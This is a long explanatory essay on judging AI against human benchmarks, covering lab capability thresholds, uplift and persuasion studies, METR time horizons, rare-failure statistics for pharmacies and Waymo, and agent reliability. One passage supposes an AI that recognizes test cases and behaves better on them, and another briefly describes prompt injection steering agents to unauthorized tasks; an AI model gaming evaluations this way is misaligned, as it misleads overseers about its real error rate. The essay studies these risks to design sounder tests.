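Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind requires roughly comparable costs, so an AI that did all the work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean every team, which would make the threshold nearly as demanding as Anthropic's, or just one, in which case an AI might reach it much sooner by automating the team with the most routine work.

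OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach. A model meets it if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise as researchers used more AI, and a new model would add less to it. OpenAI also requires less at this level, only stronger security.

All three companies' thresholds can also be met by a speedup in progress. Anthropic looks for a doubled rate, meaning two years' usual progress in one year. If computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level requires one model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind looks for progress that has already sped up substantially.

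These measures don't require deciding how good a typical researcher is. But they need several months of faster progress to detect a change, and by then the danger may already have arrived. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic had admitted in a stock-market filing that it hadn't always noticed large accelerations immediately.

Anthropic reduces the delay by counting progress it expects as well as progress it has seen. On November 10, 2026, it declared the doubling threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company said it based its decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The threshold therefore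 took effect before Anthropic believed any released model had reached it. If the company's only test had been whether AI could replace its whole staff, it would presumably have waited longer.

OpenAI has since proposed a limit on ability itself. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a November 30 post in which OpenAI's chief executive called for limits on how smart AI can become "relative to people". The article doesn't specify which people. Here too the weaker comparator is the cautious one, because a limit of twice an average adult's ability would stop development long before a limit of twice a leading scientist's. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare between models, but connecting a given value to any human's ability would take further work.

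### How uplift studies work

An uplift study measures how much an AI improves people's performance. It is the most direct test of a threshold that refers to helping novices. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three groups: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI on its own, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

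U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

They also propose a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the AI by that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Suppose 10% of people succeed alone, 30% of the AI's own attempts succeed, and 25% of people succeed with its help. The uplift ratio is 2.5, but the synergy ratio is only about 0.83 because people using the AI succeed less often than the AI does alone. A study without an AI-only group would miss this and might underestimate what a malicious user could achieve by leaving the AI to work alone.

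The uplift ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the absolute success rates. A rise from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 5 gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, although the second rise adds a thousand times as many successes. The ratio is also infinite if nobody succeeds without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has given people a new ability, but in a small study, the lack of successes without AI could easily be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 people will succeed.

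Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on such a task predicts performance on related ones before anyone relies on it. Even with that evidence, researchers can't test whether performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

Scientists usually worry more about reporting a false effect than about missing a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is worse in studies of dangerous capabilities, because a developer might then release a dangerous model. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold uplift. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and criticize earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta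 for small samples and missing control groups.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most evidence about AI and biology comes from written tests, on which leading models outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do the physical lab work. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and tended to be very small or very short.

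The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet only. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stand in for part of the work of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The uplift ratio is therefore about 0.8, but with so few successes a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. That excludes the fivefold effect Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not a doubling, which a trial of this size would detect only about one time in four at these success rates. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. When the researchers combined the task results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

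This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. It also shows how much the comparator matters, since these models would already have crossed a threshold based on beating experts in written tests, but not one based on greatly improving novices' laboratory work.

The trial tested individual novices, so it can't show how much experts would gain. Experts might gain less because they already know most of what the AI could tell them, or more because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-funded team of experts, so the trial is weak evidence about it.

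The trial also cannot show what newer models would do. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a novice who failed with an older model might succeed with a current one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from new models based on their scores on cheaper written tests. But the models in the trial scored high on such tests and gave novices little measurable help, so the prediction would need data from many more trials.

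The trial also provides little evidence about an AI that operates laboratory equipment itself. OpenAI includes that possibility in its Critical level for biology, at which a model connected to suitable tools could complete the whole process without a person. A novice's poor manual skills would then no longer limit what the AI could do.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Researchers have tested AI against very strong humans at persuasion, one of the dangerous capabilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), a study involving the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI's competitors included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships.

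The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, did research beforehand, practiced for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Much of the AI's advantage came from giving people more information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Those limits are a fair way to find out why the AI outperforms the experts, but the unrestricted AI is the better comparison for a safety threshold because someone running a fraud has no reason to slow it down.

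The canvassers were at a disadvantage too, because these conversations took place in text. People who raise money in the street or on the phone can usually use their voice, and often their face. The study shows that AI beats experts in text, where a lot of fraud and political argument takes place, but not that it would beat a canvasser on a doorstep.

Once an AI beats champion debaters at persuasion, it has reached human level whichever humans it is compared with. Assessors still need to determine how much harm its persuasion could do. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Beating debaters isn't enough to show that a model meets this threshold. If a champion changes the minds of 2 people in 100 on some question and an AI changes 6, the AI is three times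 as persuasive but still fails with 94. It could nevertheless change many minds, because it can hold a million conversations at once.

OpenAI's main framework doesn't track persuasion as a separate danger, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI published that document in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws.

### METR's time horizon

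Instead of choosing a person to beat, evaluators can measure an AI's time horizon, as Holmes and Schmitt did with Project Euler puzzles. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers had skilled people do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. They then gave AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve of this form to each model's results:

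chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. If a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1, it succeeds at two-thirds of two-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

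As with the Project Euler puzzles, comparing the AI with slower humans gives it a longer time horizon. METR usually based a task's length on the times of people who completed it, leaving out those who gave up or failed. This can make difficult tasks look shorter, because the people who finish them are likely to be faster.

METR also compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained its code, using a small number of real tasks from its own software projects. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. They were skilled, but had to learn how the code worked before they could change it.

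A model with a ten-hour horizon measured by contractors' completion times would have a horizon of between 33 minutes and two hours measured by maintainers' times. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards when the horizon reaches ten hours, and horizons double every four months. Measuring against maintainers instead of contractors would delay the safeguards by 9 to 17 months, even though the models would be the same.

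Most of METR's tasks were self-contained and had no maintainer who already knew the code, so its published horizons aren't necessarily too long by a factor of 5 to 18. The difference between maintainers' and contractors' times matters when someone applies the horizons to work inside an organization. A company that wants to know whether AI can replace its own researchers should use the times of people who know its projects. For attacks on unfamiliar software, contractors' times are probably a better comparison, because a human attacker would have to learn the code too.

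## Measuring the difference when failures are rare

METR can estimate a time horizon from a modest number of tasks because models fail at many of them. Serious safety failures are much rarer. A careful pharmacist may make one dangerous mistake in thousands of prescriptions. An assessor who tests an AI system on a few hundred prescriptions will probably see no dangerous mistakes, whether the system is better than the pharmacist or somewhat worse.

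### Passing without a single error

If a system's error rate is p and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p chooses n so that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

In the pharmacy example, a trained expert working alone makes errors on 0.3% of prescriptions, so the AI would have to process 998 in a row correctly to show that it does better. The expert and a fully independent checker together make errors on 0.03%, and the AI would have to process 9,985 in a row correctly to show that it does better than they do. Testing against a comparator that is ten times as safe takes about ten times as many prescriptions.

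This kind of test also rejects many good systems. The AI's true error rate is 0.001, a third of the expert's, yet it would pass the 998-trial test only about 37% of the time. The chance of passing depends on how the two rates compare:

| AI's true error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Same as the comparator's | 5% |
| Half the comparator's | 22% |
| A third | 37% |
| A tenth | 74% |

A longer test that allows a few errors is less likely to reject a good system. Four or fewer errors in about 3,050 prescriptions would give the same 95% confidence that the AI beats the lone expert, and the AI would pass 81% of the time.

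### Better than humans, or not much worse

A superiority test checks whether the AI is better than the comparator. A non-inferiority test checks whether it is either better or worse by less than a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. Both can use the ratio of the AI's error rate to the human error rate. The AI passes a superiority test if the whole confidence interval for the ratio is below 1, and a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin if the whole interval is below 1.2. The interval in the Swedish breast-screening trial ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed a non-inferiority test but would have failed a superiority test.

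The margin should reflect how much extra harm people would accept in return for a benefit such as shorter queues. If lone experts make 3,000 errors on a million prescriptions, a 10% margin allows 300 more. The pharmacy chain should decide whether faster service is worth 300 extra errors before it sees the results, because afterward it could choose whichever margin lets the AI pass.

An absolute margin can be far too large when the comparator is very safe. A margin of five extra errors per 10,000 is a sixth of the lone expert's 30. The expert and checker together make only 3, so the same margin would let the AI make nearly three times as many. A margin can also allow the benefit of an existing safety control to be lost. In the Danish mammography data, double reading caught about 10 percentage points more cancers than the first reader did. With a margin of 11 points, an AI no better than the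 first reader would pass.

Narrower margins require much larger tests. Suppose an AI is exactly as safe as the lone expert, and the chain already knows the expert's error rate. To have an 80% chance of passing, the AI would need to be tested on about 52,000 prescriptions if the margin is 20%, and about 206,000 if it is 10%.

### An interval for the ratio of two rates

The insurance institute's study of Waymo shows how to calculate such an interval. Teoh and colleagues based Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles on 64 crashes, and the human rate of 4.06 on 900,509. The ratio R is 1.28 ÷ 4.06, about 0.315. A standard approximation for its 95% interval is:

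R ÷ F to R × F, where F = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the two crash counts. With a = 64 and b = 900,509, F is about 1.278, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. The interval lies well below 1, so Waymo passes a superiority test against the average driver. Waymo would also pass against drivers with half the average crash rate, but not against drivers with a third of it.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because 1/900,509 is close to zero. Collecting more human data would hardly reduce it. With only three Waymo crashes, as in the study's figures for cyclists, F rises to 3.1.

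### Deaths and driverless miles

The formula for the ratio stops working when one side has no failures, as often happens with deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure formula instead. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

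A fleet that does have some fatal crashes would have to drive many more miles. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock point out that a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the fleet's death rate isn't above the human rate by more than a set margin, could require fewer. By their formula, a 10% margin would reduce the 11 billion to about 5 billion. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that automated vehicles were safe enough before companies sold them.

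Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, so it has probably passed 275 million since. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and it uses a national average that includes freeways and rural roads.

The insurance institute's data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, a distance over which average drivers would be expected to have 1.1. A fleet no safer than average would have had a one in three chance of the same record, and the result is compatible with a rate up to 2.7 times the human one.

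Average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars were in none or one, that would be good evidence that their rate is lower, but two would leave the question open. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Even a count of zero would fall just short of good evidence that the cars have a lower rate than drivers with half the average rate. Waymo's current mileage is therefore borderline for a comparison with average drivers and too small for most stricter comparisons.

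The human rate also changes. *Driving to Safety* reports that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, partly because some people drove more dangerously. That rise alone would have cut the number of failure-free miles an automated fleet needed from 270 million to 219 million.

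### What the human data leave out

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes that people don't report. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. A system with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be 17% above the uncorrected benchmark but 20% below the corrected one.

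The correction for under-reporting is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 25%, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that putting an interval around its figure isn't straightforward. An assessor can show how much this uncertainty affects the result by repeating the comparison with a strict and a loose definition of a reportable crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does something similar by bracketing police reportability on both sides.

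Differences in driving conditions can bias the comparison in either direction. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes. Slow roads probably make serious crashes less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, and driving at night is riskier. Nobody has mileage figures broken down by speed limit and light, so researchers can't fully correct for these differences.

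Researchers who hire experts for a test can control the conditions, but they rarely see enough errors to estimate the error rate precisely. By RAND's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 errors. The lone expert would make that many in 32,000 prescriptions, and the expert and checker would make that many in 320,000. If 24 such pairs processed 400 prescriptions each, they would make about three errors in total.

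The experts who volunteer may also be unusually good, or have more time per case than on a busy shift, and either would make the human error rate look too low. Taking away software that normally warns them about dangerous doses makes the rate look too high.

### Tests that are smaller than they look

An AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes nine test cases in ten and makes no errors on them, but errs on 1% of the other test cases and 1% of real cases. Its error rate in the test would be 0.1%, so it would have the same 37% chance of passing the 998-trial test as before. In real use, its error rate would be 1%, more than three times the expert's. As with an audit of human checkers, the best protection is to hide the test cases in ordinary work.

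Repeated trials can all fail because of the same fault. A test of 998 prescriptions might contain only about 100 distinct ones, each repeated ten times with new patient names. If the AI always handles all ten copies alike, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by modelling a system with two unknown failure rates, one overall and one for the run immediately after a failure. The assessor then states how likely it is that one result affects the next.

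Software updates are a further problem because they change the vehicle being measured. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Waymo mostly pools the results of all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each release.

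Suppose Waymo replaced its software every four weeks and drove 16 million miles with each version. Over that distance, average drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, three serious-injury crashes and 0.35 fatal crashes. Waymo could compare each version with average drivers on injury crashes, but barely on serious-injury crashes and not on fatal ones.

Evidence from before a system was changed can still be useful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat the failure rates before and after a change as two linked unknowns, so the old record counts to the extent that an assessor can justify a belief about how the two are related. They also suggest that a simple, unchanging safety monitor might keep a vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant while the main software changes. This is plausible for small updates, but a completely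 retrained model could correct many old errors and introduce a new one that the monitor doesn't catch.

### How reliable are AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate hides too much about how agents fail. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

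- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with rephrased instructions, broken tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Their formula for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success at every task. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. A company could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second might fail at any task and has only a 59% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

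Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with most of the gain on τ-bench. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

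The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

This is a sensible way to find common weaknesses, but the tests are too small to measure rare ones. Five runs of each of 26 customer-service tasks give 130 runs. If a model committed no severe violations in those runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. If all five runs of a task always turned out the same, the rate could be as high as 11%. The researchers also used an AI model to judge violations, which adds errors.

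Faulty answer keys cause a similar problem. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks in the original set, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out. If even one answer in a hundred in the key is wrong, a perfect system will seem to err 1% of the time, more than three times the lone pharmacist's rate.

The study compares models with each other, not with people. A human baseline for consistency would be awkward to collect because someone who repeats a task remembers it. Researchers could give people similar tasks instead, but differences between the tasks would look like human inconsistency.

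The study also leaves out deliberate attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent measures, lists resistance to attack as a separate kind of robustness. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to make an agent do an unauthorized task. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes the agent fail and then uses it repeatedly, so the failure rate on ordinary tasks is a poor measure of the danger.

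*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost $100 each and one costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,100 per failure, but about nine in ten random samples of 100 failures would include no $1 million failure and would give an average of $100.

### Counting less severe failures

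Milder failures are more common, so assessors can measure them sooner. By RAND's formula, showing a 20% reduction takes about 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths. Waymo has already driven more than the distance needed for injuries. This is partly why it uses injuries and airbag deployments as measures.

Using injuries as a stand-in for deaths assumes that an AI's injury crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human ones. If an AI had 80% fewer injury crashes but each was five times as likely to kill someone, it would cause as many deaths as human drivers. Waymo's data show no sign of such a pattern, since serious injuries have fallen even more than injuries in general, but the data include few serious crashes.

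Some convenient measures have no human counterpart. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. That suggests many of the collisions were trivial, but Waymo says nobody can yet estimate the equivalent figure for human drivers with much certainty.

Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, are even less suitable. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but not for safety claims. A company could reduce the number by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

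### Simulation and matched cases

A simulator can produce years of driving in days. *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated that it crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The gap is so large that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to show that the program isn't ready.

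A comparison with a small gap would require much more. The researchers gave the program perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out any failures to see other vehicles. They also used a human figure of 1.86 crashes per million miles, which appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. This difference in counting hardly matters for a 2,000-fold gap, but it could reverse a narrow result. A useful check would be to put simulated human drivers in the same traffic and see whether they crash as often as real ones.

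Assessors can also concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose handwritten prescriptions make up 1% of the total but account for half of the AI's errors. A random sample of 1,000 prescriptions would include only about ten of them. The chain could instead test 1,000 handwritten and 1,000 printed prescriptions, then weight the results by 1% and 99%. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that researchers already use this technique, called importance sampling, for automated vehicles. It works best when the assessor knows which cases are hard for the AI, including any that look easy to people.

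Giving people and the AI the same cases removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose the expert and a different AI both process the same 10,000 prescriptions. The expert makes 30 errors and the AI makes 20, including 15 on the same prescriptions. The ratio of the AI's errors to the expert's is 0.67. If the assessor ignores the overlap, the interval is 0.38 to 1.17, so the AI could be worse. But the shared errors don't show which is more accurate. On the 20 prescriptions that only one of them got wrong, the expert made 15 of the errors and the AI made 5. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

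The choice of cases can still favor one side. In Waymo's simulations of the fatal Chandler crashes, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But every case was a crash that people had failed to avoid, so the set leaves out situations that people handle easily and the software might not.

### Evidence from before the test

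A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the error rate, which can draw on design reviews and earlier tests, and updates it with the test results. But Zhao and colleagues explain that when failures are few or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the initial belief. An assessor who picks a convenient mathematical curve for that belief may be adding assumptions that nobody has justified.

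Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for a statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the error rate is at most 0.0003." It then uses the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If the test produces no errors, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε. The table applies the formula to the pharmacy, with ε = 0.0003 and p = 0.003.

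| Initial confidence that the AI errs on at most 0.0003 | Error-free trials for 95% confidence that it beats the lone expert |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 1,600 |
| 50% | About 1,090 |
| 80% | About 580 |
| 90% | About 280 |

Someone who was already 95% confident would need no trials at all, so the starting level of confidence shouldn't come from the developer's optimism. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence such as the record of similar systems or the verification of a simple safety monitor. Such evidence is harder to find for a language model, because its developer can't prove that the design is correct.

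Salako and Muhammad show that vague failure records can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors use them conservatively. In their synthetic example, a monitor that decides when a vehicle should intervene makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish between the two kinds, although a missed hazard may be much more dangerous.

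### Learning after release

Some questions can be answered only with data from real use, so a developer can start small and expand as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier proposal of this kind, confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports predictions about the next. The predictions can't reach very far ahead. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a million trips without a failure imply only about a 50% chance that the next million will also be free of failures. For the next 100,000 trips, the chance is about 91%.

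Frequent checks need statistical rules that account for repeated testing. If a regulator tests a system every month for decline, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. The regulator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for each test, but will then take longer to notice a real decline.

Monitoring suits failures that are small enough to learn from. A pharmacy chain can try an AI in one shop, find that it misreads an abbreviation, and fix the error before the other shops use the system. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a developer can't wait for one to happen before estimating the failure rate.

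## From a human benchmark to a release threshold

Turning a human error rate into a release threshold requires deciding what counts as a failure, how much worse than people the AI may be, how strong the evidence must be, where the AI may operate, and who loses if the results are unclear. Two regulators who agree on which humans to compare an AI with can disagree about all of these, so one may approve an AI that the other rejects.

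### A threshold for the pharmacy

The pharmacy chain wants its AI to take over the expert's job while the checker stays. It writes its rule before the test begins:

- Use: the AI may copy printed prescriptions for adults. Experts still copy everything else.
- Comparator: an expert and a checker on ordinary working days. In an unannounced audit of such prescriptions, checkers missed 30% of the experts' errors, so each pair made 9 errors per 10,000.
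- Outcome: a wrong drug, dose or instruction that gets past the checker. A misspelled address doesn't count.
- Margin: zero, because patients gain little from faster copying. A margin of one extra error per 10,000 would shorten the test by a tenth, but would allow 100 extra errors in every million prescriptions.
- Confidence: 95%.
- Burden of proof: the vendor has to show that the AI and a checker make fewer errors than the present pair.

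The AI and a checker then process 10,200 prescriptions, and an independent team rereads them all. The AI passes if no more than four errors get past the checker. If checkers miss 30% of the AI's errors too, 3 errors per 10,000 will get past them, and the AI has about an 81% chance of passing.

The next table keeps the length of the test and the confidence the same and changes only the comparator.

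| Comparator | Errors per 10,000 | Errors allowed in the test | Chance that the AI alone passes | Chance that the AI and a checker pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 50 | 39 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Trained expert, working alone | 30 | 21 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Expert with the audited checker | 9 | 4 | 3% | 81% |
| Expert with a fully independent checker | 3 | 0 | Under 1% | 5% |

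Under the chain's own rule, the AI can probably replace the expert, but not both the expert and the checker. The bottom row would be unfair because it compares an AI and an ordinary checker with an expert and a checker who is better than any the chain employs.

The burden of proof matters when the result is unclear. With four errors or fewer, the vendor has shown that the AI is safer than the present arrangement, and with fifteen or more, a critic has shown that it is more dangerous. A result from five to fourteen errors shows neither. If the vendor bears the burden, the chain can't install the AI after any of these unclear results. If critics bear it, the chain could install an AI that made fourteen errors in the test, even though the present pair would be expected to make about nine.

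There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the vendor, who profits from the release and can pay for a longer test. But a longer test delays the release, and people go on making errors in the meantime.

### Releasing early or waiting

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, asked how many people would die while the country waited for perfect automated cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes the model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to answer him. They published the results in *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which compares two policies. One lets consumers use automated cars as soon as the cars are 10% safer than the average driver, and the other makes them wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

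Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when autonomous cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve. In the long term, waiting to release the cars did not reduce deaths in any scenario. At best, it led to about as many deaths as releasing them early, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that cars that reach the road sooner can also improve sooner.

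Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If every automated car is safer than the driver it replaces, and early release doesn't slow down anything that comes later, waiting can't save lives. The main objection is that early crashes could turn the public against the technology.

Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving. For ten years, automated cars are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving, which saves 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in total. The cars then become 75% safer and do half of the driving, which saves 15,000 lives a year. If anger over the early crashes keeps them at a tenth of the driving for one extra year, they save only 3,000 lives that year. As a result, 12,000 more people die, three times the number saved by ten years of early release. But if the early driving brings the better cars a year sooner,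 it saves an additional 14,600 lives. Either effect could easily outweigh the lives that the first cars save directly, so the dispute is mostly about how early release affects later progress.

Early failures may also harm people who never accepted the risk, such as pedestrians. In the example, the first cars kill 3,600 people a year on roads where human drivers would have killed 4,000, and some of the 3,600 would have survived if a human had been driving. A defender of early release can reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, but that reply works only if pedestrians as a group become safer.

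A 10% lower death rate is also too small a difference to confirm before release, since by the formula in *Driving to Safety* a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show it. A regulator who followed the early-release policy might therefore approve cars that were less safe than the average driver.

### What driving has shown since 2017

Nobody has tested RAND's early-release policy on a large scale. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver in its benchmark, so by that measure they already exceed the stricter policy's 75% threshold for release. Waymo also owns its cars, chooses where they drive and can withdraw them in a day, whereas RAND modelled consumer cars.

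Cruise is better evidence about backlash. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But the incident didn't stop Cruise's main rival, Waymo, which had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025, according to the Department for Transport, and nearly five times as many by the end of June 2026. A run of deaths might have a different effect.

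There is less evidence that cars improve because they drive more. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% in the earlier data and 95% in the later data, but both figures are based on very few crashes. Even if the cars did improve, better computers or simulations could have been the reason.

The number of lives saved is also still tiny. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, and average drivers covering the same distance would be in about five fatal crashes a year. Saving as many lives as RAND modelled would require thousands of times as much automated driving.

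### Removing one check at a time

A developer can release an AI sooner and with less risk by doing so in stages. The AI first works under the same checks as people, and the developer removes each check only when there is evidence that the arrangement will stay as safe without it.

The pharmacy chain might begin by having a checker read every prescription before the patient gets the medicine. Later she would read them all at the end of the day, and eventually only one in ten. If the AI makes 10 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, 3 reach patients in the first stage. In the second stage all 10 do, because the medicine has left before she looks. She can still phone 7 of those patients, which may prevent harm, but under the chain's rule the AI would have to stay in the first stage, because 10 errors reaching patients is more than the present pair's 9.

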